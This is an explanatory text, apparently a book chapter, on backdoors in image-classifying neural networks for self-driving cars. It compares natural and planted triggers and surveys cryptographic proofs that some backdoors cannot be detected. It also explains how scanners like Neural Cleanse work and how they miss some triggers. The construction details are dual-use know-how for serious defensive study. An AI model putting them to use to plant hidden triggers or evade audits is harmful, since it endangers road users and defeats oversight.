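Not all of the 315 are equally worrying. One type of trigger replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked 99.95% of the time on average in 20 CIFAR-10 networks, but this is not much of a weakness, because half of the picture really does show the other class. Small patches averaged 88% in the same networks, which is a more serious weakness. Slight warping of the picture, a known type of planted trigger, averaged only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues concluded that it has no natural counterpart. If warping reliably changed a network's answer, that would be better evidence of tampering than if a patch did.

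Some weaknesses come from the task itself. In *EX-RAY* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues examined networks from IARPA's programme that classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. One untampered network had to distinguish two blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. A search for triggers found a patch resembling the second sign's symbol, and two well-known scanners wrongly reported the network as tampered. Real speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by a single digit, and any network that can read them must change its answer when a patch turns the 3 into an 8.

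By their count, up to 40% of the 552 untampered networks in that round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Limiting the search to small patches would have reduced the false alarms, but the planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so the search could have missed the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues let one scanner consider patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 untampered networks.

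### How much a suspicious pattern proves

Take an invented case in which one network in 1,000 contains a planted backdoor. A search finds a trigger-like pattern in every tampered network and in 40% of untampered ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a network with such a pattern is tampered is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.4} \approx 0.0025$$

or one in 400. The discovery has made tampering only 2.5 times more likely than before. If the search finds a pattern in every untampered network as well, the discovery makes no difference at all. The auditor needs a stricter criterion, one that few untampered networks meet.

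Adversarial examples were a problem throughout IARPA's programme. Reese and colleagues call them a confounder, because a patch that strongly changes a network's answer could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The organisers therefore made their test networks as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, and kept accuracy high so that detectors would not mistake a badly trained network for a tampered one. False alarms still remained a major issue. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the untampered networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, counting only each team's best detector.

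In the round that Liu and colleagues studied, this figure was 3%, compared with their 40%. The figures measure different things, since a network can contain a trigger-like pattern without fooling most of the detectors. Some teams had also added filters to remove false alarms, including Liu and colleagues' method.

Reese and colleagues also tested directly whether untampered sign-reading networks have weaknesses as strong as planted triggers, by optimising patches against both tampered and untampered networks. Large patches in the background worked on nearly all of them, probably because the patch became the main "sign" in the picture. The more informative test used small patches on the sign, covering 5–15% of its area, like the programme's planted triggers. Some of these worked more than 80% of the time on tampered networks, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger or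 something equivalent. Apart from such rediscoveries, tampered and untampered networks gave similar results, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

Tao and colleagues measured their 93.82% under different conditions, so the two results may not conflict. Their networks had ordinary training, and they inserted the patch directly into the image file. The sign-reading networks had some training against adversarial examples, and the researchers closely reproduced the processing used for the training images. A patch that works almost every time is therefore better evidence of tampering in a network trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary one.

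### Is the trigger just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that imperfect detectors are only part of the difficulty. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, without changing any labels. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a reviewer would have had little reason to remove them.

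Adding a tennis ball to a picture was also enough to make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", even though nobody had changed the training data. An attacker could use the ball just like a planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

They support this with examples rather than a general impossibility proof, and the condition about assumptions matters because a road-sign auditor does know something about the data. Hats appear naturally in photographs, but a sticker with a particular grid of black and white squares should not help predict a speed limit. The argument does establish that every detection method depends on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. For example, many trigger searches assume a small trigger, and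 the hat is too big for them. Other methods assume that pictures with the trigger form a separate group in the network's internal values, which an attacker can also work to prevent.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average output on pictures with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ such pictures. They define the feature's strength as

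$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

which is the effect of adding one more picture. A further picture of a rare dog breed might improve the network's answers for that breed considerably, while one more picture with sky in it changes very little. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, they added a red square to 1% of the pictures and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data to measure its strength. They also developed a cheaper approximation, since nobody could train a driving network 100,000 times. Either way, the auditor needs the training data, and the method can't detect an edit to the finished weights, which leaves no altered pictures behind.

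The reason given for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature is that an attacker would do better to use any stronger natural feature, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker trigger first. Fixing the strongest weakness first is sensible, but it changes the goal from detecting tampering to finding the network's worst weakness.

### Telling a trigger from an adversarial example

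The size of the change that fools a vision system is a poor guide to whether the system has been tampered with. Adversarial examples are often fainter than a sticker, but so are some planted triggers, and natural patches can be smaller than planted ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests a difference of scale. For an input of $d$ numbers, its planted backdoors need a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these changes are about 2.5 and 100. However, the $\sqrt{d}$ figure comes from general results on how far a typical input can be from a change of label, and the actual distance can be much smaller. The untampered toy classifier needs a shift of only 2, however many numbers the input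 has.

Testing whether a pattern works across many pictures is a more useful way to recognise tampering. An adversarial example computed for one picture may not work on the next, while a sticker trigger should work on almost any stop sign. In IARPA's sign-reading networks, a threshold of 80% success separated planted triggers from natural weaknesses fairly well. The same threshold would have wrongly flagged the classifier on which a patch succeeded 93.82% of the time. It would also miss a stealth attack that works only on one chosen picture and its close variants.

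A pattern's appearance can add to the evidence. Reese and colleagues replaced their optimised patches with plain black, random noise or a sign the network had never seen. At the small size, noise and unfamiliar signs almost always fooled the network less than 10% of the time, though black patches on the sign sometimes did better. A pattern usually has to be optimised against a network to fool it reliably, so a simple logo that works on nearly every stop sign would be suspicious.

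Another test is to try the pattern on an independently trained network. Natural backdoors come largely from the training data, so other networks trained on similar data should tend to share them, whereas an edit to one file affects only that file. Tao and colleagues built four patterns using three networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and the weakest still changed about half of the answers on some networks. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) reports that patterns from an untampered network always worked on a tampered one, but not the reverse.

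Testers could try the pattern on an earlier version of the driving network, from before the suspected tampering. If it fails there, tampering becomes more likely but not certain, because a natural pattern fitted to a single network might also fail on others. Tao and colleagues fitted each pattern to three networks at once, which favours patterns that transfer. If the pattern works on both versions, the newer one may still have been tampered with, because both may have learned from the same altered pictures.

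Liu and colleagues' method finds a small set of units inside the network whose values distinguish two classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs. Swapping these values between pictures of the two classes also swaps the labels. The method then finds the units that distinguish stop signs with the pattern from stop signs without it. If the two sets overlap heavily, it treats the pattern as natural. A patch that looks like a digit might activate the units that normally respond to digits, while an arbitrary sticker might activate quite different ones. Adding this check to a trigger-inversion scanner removed 78–100% of its false alarms, but missed detections rose by up to 30%. An attacker might be able to evade the check by choosing a trigger that resembles part of a speed-limit sign.

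Only the attacker knows the planted trigger, but outsiders with a copy of the tampered network can often make a working trigger of their own, so secrecy does not clearly separate planted triggers from adversarial examples. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They added noise and a denoising step to make a tampered classifier less sensitive to tiny changes, then searched for larger changes that fooled it. The resulting pictures contained coloured regions. A person could cut out one of these regions, or copy its colour, to make a new trigger that worked at least as well as the original. The same procedure did not break untampered classifiers, so it could serve as a test for tampering, but it depends on human judgement and applies mainly to patch triggers.

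Editing the weights directly can hide a backdoor's trigger better than altering the training data. In one test on networks that read house numbers, Hong and colleagues found that reconstructed trigger patterns worked about 97% of the time when the backdoor came from altered training data, but only about 19% when it came from direct editing. With another type of network, the figures were about 27% and 23%, so the advantage is not consistent. Goldwasser and colleagues use cryptography to make a backdoor that, under standard assumptions, nobody can find or use without a secret key.

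Secrecy is of limited use to an auditor as a test for tampering, because any pattern the auditor finds by searching the network can be found without knowing the secret. An investigator who recovers a sticker from a crash site can learn more by checking whether a search of the network would ever have led to it.

Printing, distance and weather might also help to distinguish adversarial patterns from planted triggers. If the 7.5-centimetre mark from the earlier example carries an 8-by-8 grid, each square is less than a pixel wide at 30 metres, so neighbouring squares blur together. An adversarial pattern that depends on exact pixel values will probably stop working, while a trigger planted using blurred and distant examples may still work. But an attacker can also optimise an adversarial patch for blur and distance, and planted triggers sometimes fail outdoors, as earlier attacks on lane detectors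 did. IARPA's sign-reading experiments simulated the weather, and *BadNets* tested its sticker outdoors in only one photograph. This is too little evidence to conclude that a pattern that still works on the road is a reliable sign of tampering.

### Would robust training remove the cover?

If untampered networks had no adversarial weaknesses, any reliable trigger would be suspicious. *Adversarial training* tries to remove these weaknesses. For each training picture, the software searches for the small change that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture:

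$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size, $y$ is the label in the training data and $L$ measures the error.

Adversarial training can also prevent a backdoor from forming. Suppose an attacker adds stop signs with a faint mark and the label "speed limit" to the training data. If the mark is within the permitted size, the training software can add the same mark to ordinary stop signs when it searches for changes that fool the network. Those signs keep the label "stop", so the network is trained on marked stop signs with contradictory labels.

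*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an experiment in which a backdoor always succeeded after ordinary training with 5% altered data, but never after adversarial training. Even with larger shares of altered data, adversarial training kept the success rate at or below 5%. The error on worst-case pictures during training rose from 0.09 with clean data to 0.13 with 5% altered data and 0.41 with the largest share. A developer who knows what error to expect could treat such a rise as a warning.

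*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several less encouraging studies, in which networks trained to resist certain adversarial attacks became more vulnerable to backdoors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the outcome depends on how the training images are changed. Training on spatial changes, which move parts of the picture instead of altering its brightness, gave notable protection against common patch triggers.

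Retraining a network against one kind of natural backdoor can also leave it vulnerable to others. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network against patches, the success rate of natural patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points. The half-and-half pictures still worked every time. Retraining against changes of visual style left the success rate of patches at 82.12%.

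Adversarial training might make an auditor's work harder. In IARPA's programme, the untampered networks that most detectors wrongly flagged tended to have had stronger adversarial training. The pattern did not appear in every round, and Reese and colleagues don't claim that the training caused the errors. The pattern may arise because the image changes that fool robust networks tend to resemble real features of other classes, and so could look more like deliberate triggers.

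The simulator attacks in *AD²* and *Beyond Crash*, both from 2026, succeeded without tampering. These results give little reason to think that driving networks are robust enough for any of this to work, although the targets were research systems and the networks in commercial cars may be more robust. Robust training also protects only the weights it produces. Someone who edits the file afterwards can add a backdoor to a robust network, and an auditor who trusts its training record may be less inclined to look for one.

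### Blame and repair

One reply is that if a sticker can make a car ignore a stop sign, the car needs fixing whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which are usually honest mistakes but still need a patch. On this view, intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but a manufacturer doesn't have to establish intent before protecting the public.

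Liu and colleagues agree that a weakness's origin matters for blame, but think it also matters for repair. If two signs differ only by a small symbol, retraining can't remove the weakness without making the network worse at telling them apart. The manufacturer may have to accept it and rely on a map or another safeguard. In their experiments, planted backdoors were easier to mitigate than natural ones. They still argue that nobody should use a network with a planted backdoor.

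The reply is right about the sticker in front of the auditor, but less convincing about what else the manufacturer has to check. If the weakness is natural, the manufacturer has reason to examine the training pictures and any other networks trained on them. If it was planted, someone had access to the data, the training process or the file, and may have left other triggers in the same network or altered other networks. Removing the one known trigger would leave those in place. A manufacturer that cannot tell whether the weakness was planted can repair it first, but should keep an exact copy of the original weights, because retraining overwrites the evidence.

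## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

For years, researchers built detectors for new backdoor attacks and then designed attacks that evaded them. When a detector missed a backdoor, a better one might still have found it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for certain networks, no detector can find a backdoor in a reasonable time. The proofs rely on the kind of assumption that underlies modern encryption. The strongest proof applies to much simpler networks than those in cars.

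### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which digits of their form to change. For a self-driving car, the outsourced network could be a classifier that labels signs "stop" or "speed limit".

An honest firm runs a training algorithm, Train, and delivers the resulting network $h$. A dishonest firm uses a pair of algorithms instead:

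- **Backdoor** takes the same data and produces a network $\tilde h$ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any picture and the key, and produces a very similar picture that $\tilde h$ labels differently.

The trigger is therefore a small change to the picture, which can differ from one picture to the next.

An auditor receives one network, without knowing which firm made it, and runs a test $A$ that outputs 1 for "tampered". The two kinds of network are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient test,

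$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

A test that flags 30% of tampered networks and 30% of clean ones has a difference of zero, so it is useless. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security, like the length of a key. The difference is "negligible" if, as $n$ grows, it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other fixed power of $1/n$. The definition allows for a test that tries every possible key, but such a test would take far too long to run.

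A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it by querying the network, and *white-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it even with access to all the weights. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy can still reveal either kind.

### A network that checks for a signature

The simplest way to hide a backdoor is to put it behind a password. In a warm-up example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the network computes one bit from each of $n$ groups of input numbers and compares the result with a stored pattern. An ordinary input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, and the attacker can make any picture match by changing at most $n$ numbers. But a white-box auditor can read the pattern in the network and use it to trigger the backdoor.

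A digital signature avoids storing a secret. The attacker keeps the secret key, as a manufacturer does when it signs updates, and the network contains only the public key. The network treats a picture as three parts: nearly all of the picture ($w$), one bit for the label the attacker wants ($y$), and a few hundred bits that may contain a signature ($\sigma$). It computes

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the label } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

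To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs $w$ and $y$ and writes the signature into the picture. Storing the signature in the lowest bits of some colour values changes each of those values by at most one brightness level. A 512-bit signature would use about 0.001% of the 51 million colour values in a 17-megapixel picture.

The tampered network gives exactly the same answer as the original on any picture without a valid signature. Finding a picture on which they differ therefore requires forging a signature, which is infeasible even for someone who can read every weight. Having old signed pictures doesn't help, because seeing valid signatures doesn't make it easier to forge new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*.

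The theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", stated informally, is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers believe SHA-256 is one. The assumption is mild and the theorem doesn't depend on the network's design, so a black-box audit cannot rule out backdoors in any network, however many pictures the auditor can feasibly try.

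A white-box auditor has a better chance. The network needs units that check the signature and a switch that lets the result override the normal answer. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. An auditor who compares the architecture with the specified design could investigate the extra units, and might establish that there is a backdoor without being able to activate it. Their paper also describes a version that fits the check into four layers and looks more like an ordinary network, but does not prove that this version is white-box undetectable. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature method to image classification, again for black-box auditors.

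### Tampering only with the random numbers

To defeat a white-box auditor, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to *random Fourier features*, a training method from 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights the software draws at random from the bell curve and never trains. Each hidden unit computes

$$\phi(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

where $g$ is the unit's list of random weights and $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the units' outputs into one sum. The sign of that sum decides the label.

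A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each unit's weights so that $g\cdot k$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −3.5. Adding $k$ to the picture then gives

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot (x+k)+b)\big)=\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)+2\pi\, g\cdot k\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

For example, if $g\cdot x+b$ is 0.1, the unit outputs 0.81. If $g\cdot k$ is 2.5, adding $k$ to $x$ raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the output becomes −0.81. All the units change sign together, so the sum does too, and "stop" becomes "speed limit". The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, not with the data or the training of the final weights.

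Anyone who knows $k$ can expose the tampering by computing $g\cdot k$ for every unit. An auditor who doesn't know $k$ has to find the one direction in which the weights form thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If $k$ has length 20 and involves 100 input numbers, the layers are 0.05 apart, and measuring the weights along a direction that is off by much more than a degree blurs the layers together. A random guess in 100 dimensions comes within a degree less than once in $10^{170}$ tries.

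The proof has to cover every detection method, since some might be much better than guessing. It shows that anyone with an efficient detector could solve a hard problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points. One version of the problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points from a description of the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method for hundreds of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

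The informal theorem is that, if such lattice problems are hard in the worst case, random Fourier features have a white-box undetectable backdoor for any distribution of data. An auditor cannot detect it even with the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of random data.

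Unlike a signature, the key is the same for every picture. Anyone who obtains a picture both before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a small backdoored network with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. Adding the key changed 86.9% of the answers, and more than 99% after they adjusted one parameter. Six statistical checks of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from a clean network.

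The experiment is good evidence that building such a backdoor takes only ordinary scientific software. It provides little evidence about detection, because the researchers did not show that their checks could have caught a known irregularity. They also point out that the lattice argument applies as networks grow, and nobody has shown that the problem is hard at the size used in the experiment.

In one of their control measurements, adding a random fake key changed about 49% of the answers. This confirms that the backdoor depends on the real key, but it also means the network was extremely fragile to begin with. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the related criticism that, in the original construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. The hidden backdoor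 therefore gives the attacker little additional power.

### The consequence for certifying robustness

Suppose a training algorithm produced only networks without adversarial examples, but a dishonest developer could plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The developer could then deliver a network in which every picture has a nearby adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish that network from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness.

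If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient certifier who never approves a vulnerable network must also reject nearly all the robust networks that the training algorithm produces. Otherwise, the certifier's decisions would reveal the backdoor. The argument doesn't apply to a certifier who has further information, such as proof that the random numbers came from an honest source. It also requires an undetectable backdoor for that particular training algorithm. The random-features network in the experiment was far from robust even without the key.

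### How far the proofs reach driving networks

The 2022 white-box proofs cover a single hidden layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a driving network has many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the known distribution gives a natural standard for what a clean network looks like. Nobody has such a standard for the trained weights of a driving network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive training.

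More recent work has come closer to real networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the faint-pattern idea to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) hides a backdoor in a modern classifier's internal values, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence that it resists defences as experimental.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own proof covers deep networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must be a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and training must leave this layer unchanged. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an auditor's advantage over guessing is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$,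 which is 1% when a million input numbers are compressed into 100.

This backdoor's key adds or subtracts 1 at every input number, yet hardly changes the first layer's output. The attacker can use it to create two different inputs that the network processes almost identically, but the key alone does not turn "stop" into "speed limit".

The camera is another obstacle, because the attacker in the signature construction signs nearly the whole picture, and sensor noise makes every frame slightly different. A sticker printed in advance can't contain a valid signature for a picture not yet taken. A simpler design could accept one fixed signed code, but then anyone who photographed the sticker could copy it. The camera would also have to read every bit of the code correctly. If each of 512 bits had a 99% chance of being read correctly, the whole code would be read correctly only 0.6% of the time.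 Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the construction less brittle.

The random-features key has to change particular input numbers by particular amounts, which is hard to do with a sticker because it moves across the picture as the car approaches. An attacker who can alter the digital picture between the camera and the network avoids this difficulty, but could also feed the network a false picture and so would not need a backdoor.

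The proofs also compare tampered networks with those produced by a prescribed training algorithm. The random-features result is impressive because a customer can specify the algorithm and the data, check both, and still receive a backdoored network. A company that trains its own driving networks keeps changing its data, code and architecture, so it may have no fixed algorithm to use for comparison. The formal definition of undetectability then doesn't apply, but the auditor also has no baseline to compare the network with.

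None of these proofs shows that a scanner must fail on driving networks. A scanner could catch every backdoor planted in a driving network so far without contradicting the proofs, but it could not be guaranteed to work on all possible networks.

### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

Cryptographers have a more general tool, the *indistinguishability obfuscator*. It rewrites a program, without changing its behaviour, to make it very hard to analyse. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently work out which one a rewritten version came from.

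*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies this to neural networks. The developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The result covers a much broader range of networks than the one for random features, but it requires honest developers to obfuscate their networks too, because otherwise the obfuscation would expose the attacker.

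Known obfuscators are far too inefficient for practical use, let alone for a network that must process 20 frames a second. A regulator could also refuse to approve obfuscated networks. This result matters more as a limit on what any detection method can guarantee than as a description of a likely attack on a car.

### A game the defender can win

The auditor's task changes if there is a particular picture to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

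1. The attacker chooses a distribution of pictures and an original network $f$.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger picture $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a network $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pictures.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random picture or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

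The defender can read the weights and run the network on other pictures. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

Choosing the trigger at random prevents a trick that would make the game hopeless for the defender. Suppose each network in a class outputs "yes" for exactly one picture. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original network that outputs "yes" for the trigger and a backdoored network that outputs "yes" for some other picture. Whichever network the defender received would almost always output "no" for the picture that came with it. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that detecting a backdoor always requires an assumption, and here the assumption is that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

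With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(V\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $V$ is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of networks is. It is the largest number of pictures for which the class contains a network for every possible combination of labels. The same quantity determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class.

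The defender wins by learning the function again. In the example of the sticker with an 8-by-8 grid, a random grid would activate the backdoor about once in 3.6 billion tries. Suppose the distribution consists of stop signs with random grids. The defender uses the suspect network to label a sample of 720 million such pictures. The chance that any of them activates the backdoor is at most one in five. The defender uses the sample to predict the label of the picture under examination, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is "stop" and the suspect network labels it "speed limit", the picture is probably the trigger.

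For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, each prediction from a clean sample is wrong for at most about one in 720,000 random pictures. With a VC dimension of a billion, which large networks can reach, the bound gives no guarantee. The result also does not cover ordinary traffic scenes, where the sticker would never appear by chance.

The learning method in this proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that, when the defender's time is limited, any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from examples drawn from any distribution. This is a much stronger condition than ordinary training succeeding on road pictures, so the theorem doesn't provide a ready-made defence for driving networks.

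Defending against backdoors can be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the input bits are random, at most about one input in a million passes through 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit that deep, so the defender can check for one by counting the questions that the suspicious input passes through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

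For logical circuits in general, the defender also loses if one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist. An attacker can then hide the altered answer so well that no efficient defender does meaningfully better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Large enough neural networks can compute any such circuit, so this limit applies to them as a class. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They also note that a defender with the secret used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger, which suggests that records of how a developer made a network can help even when the network is unreadable.

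Looking for parts that are almost never active may not be enough to find a backdoor, even without obfuscation. The paper includes an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on only one of $2^n$ inputs. In the altered formula, every operation receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no part of it is like the toy unit that fires once in a billion inputs.

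### Why the two lines of work agree

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether an auditor with no suspicious picture to start from can tell that someone has tampered with a network. Christiano and colleagues ask whether one given picture activates a backdoor, because the earlier work had shown that the first question cannot be answered in general. Their attacker must also work with a random trigger, while Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker picks the key. These differences explain part of the apparent conflict between the results, and computing time explains the rest. A defender with unlimited time could forge signatures and solve lattice problems, but one with limited time can fail to answer either question.

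Tampering is much easier to detect with the right pictures. Anyone who can read the network and has a signed picture can watch the signature check succeed. An investigator who recovers a random-features key $k$ from two pictures can compute $g\cdot k$ for every hidden unit. If the investigator obtained $k$ without using the weights, the chance that all the results fall within 0.1 of a half-integer in an untampered network with 1,200 units is about $10^{-839}$.

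If a car saves the exact pictures that reach its network, investigators may be able to prove that a backdoor exists after an attacker has used it, even if nobody could have detected it beforehand. They will rarely have the same picture without the key for comparison, but Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use of one key could leave a detectable pattern in the saved pictures.

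## Scanning a finished model for backdoors

The proofs don't rule out a scanner that finds most of the backdoors people plant in practice. Suppose an auditor has the weights of a network that labels road signs and a few hundred ordinary pictures, but no trusted copy of the network and no suspicious picture. The auditor can search for a pattern that acts as a trigger (trigger inversion) or look for traces of tampering in the weights (weight analysis). IARPA's TrojAI programme tested both kinds of detector on thousands of networks, some of which identified traffic signs in street scenes.

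### Searching for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (2019), the best-known trigger inversion method, relies on backdoors making one label unusually easy to produce. Making an untampered network label every kind of sign "speed limit" usually requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the network has the sticker backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. For each label, the method finds the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to every other kind of sign. It then checks whether one pattern is much smaller than the rest.

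A pattern consists of a picture $p$, which holds its colours, and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pasting it onto an ordinary picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. At 0.25, an original brightness of 100 and a pattern brightness of 200 give 125. For a target label $t$, the software keeps the weights $w$ fixed and solves

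$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\Big[\text{average over } x \text{ of } L\big(f(x';w),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i m_i\Big]$$

The term with $L$ is the classification loss, which is small when the network labels the altered pictures $t$. The sum over the mask penalises large patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the loss. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search may return a pattern that covers half the picture, and if it is too high, the pattern shrinks to nothing and no longer changes any labels. The software starts from a random pattern and improves $m$ and $p$ step by step, just as ordinary training improves the weights.

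The last step is a test for outliers. In an invented network with ten labels, the smallest patterns might cover 12, 61, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 97 pixels, where the 12-pixel pattern is for "speed limit". Their median is 79, and the median distance from 79 is 7.5 pixels. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 11.1 pixels. The speed-limit pattern is 6.0 units below the median and the next smallest is 1.6 units below. The method flags labels more than 2 units below, so it flags only "speed limit". The auditor also gets the pattern and can paste it onto new pictures to see whether it works.

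A threshold of 2 is loose for a network with many labels. If pattern sizes in an untampered network were independent and followed a bell curve, each label would have a 2.3% chance of being flagged. For the 43 kinds of sign in GTSRB, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. Natural backdoors, which also produce small patterns, add to the false alarms.

### Triggers that escape the search

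*Neural Cleanse* looks for one small pattern that makes the model give every kind of picture the same label, so it can miss a backdoor that relabels only stop signs. IARPA's organisers built many networks with this kind of backdoor. They also put the trigger on other signs but kept those signs' correct labels, so the network learned to respond to it on only one kind of sign. To find such a backdoor, an auditor has to search each pair of original and target labels separately. With 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

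According to Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, *Neural Cleanse* needs more than eight days to scan a network with 250 labels, or about 46 minutes per label. At that pace, 1,806 searches would take 58 days. K-Arm, a method from IARPA's programme, saves time by concentrating on labels whose patterns are already small or are shrinking fast. It sometimes returns to the others at random, because the right label's pattern can shrink slowly at first. In one of IARPA's networks, the pattern for the true target was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with *Neural Cleanse* and another earlier method.

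The penalty on size makes a trigger harder to find when it covers the whole picture. Some of IARPA's triggers were colour filters, like those in photo apps, that gave the entire scene a sepia tone. Later methods search for a change in the network's internal values, or for a transformation of the whole picture, instead of a patch. The outlier test would also fail if six of the ten labels in the invented example had small patterns, because the median would then be small too and none of the six would stand out.

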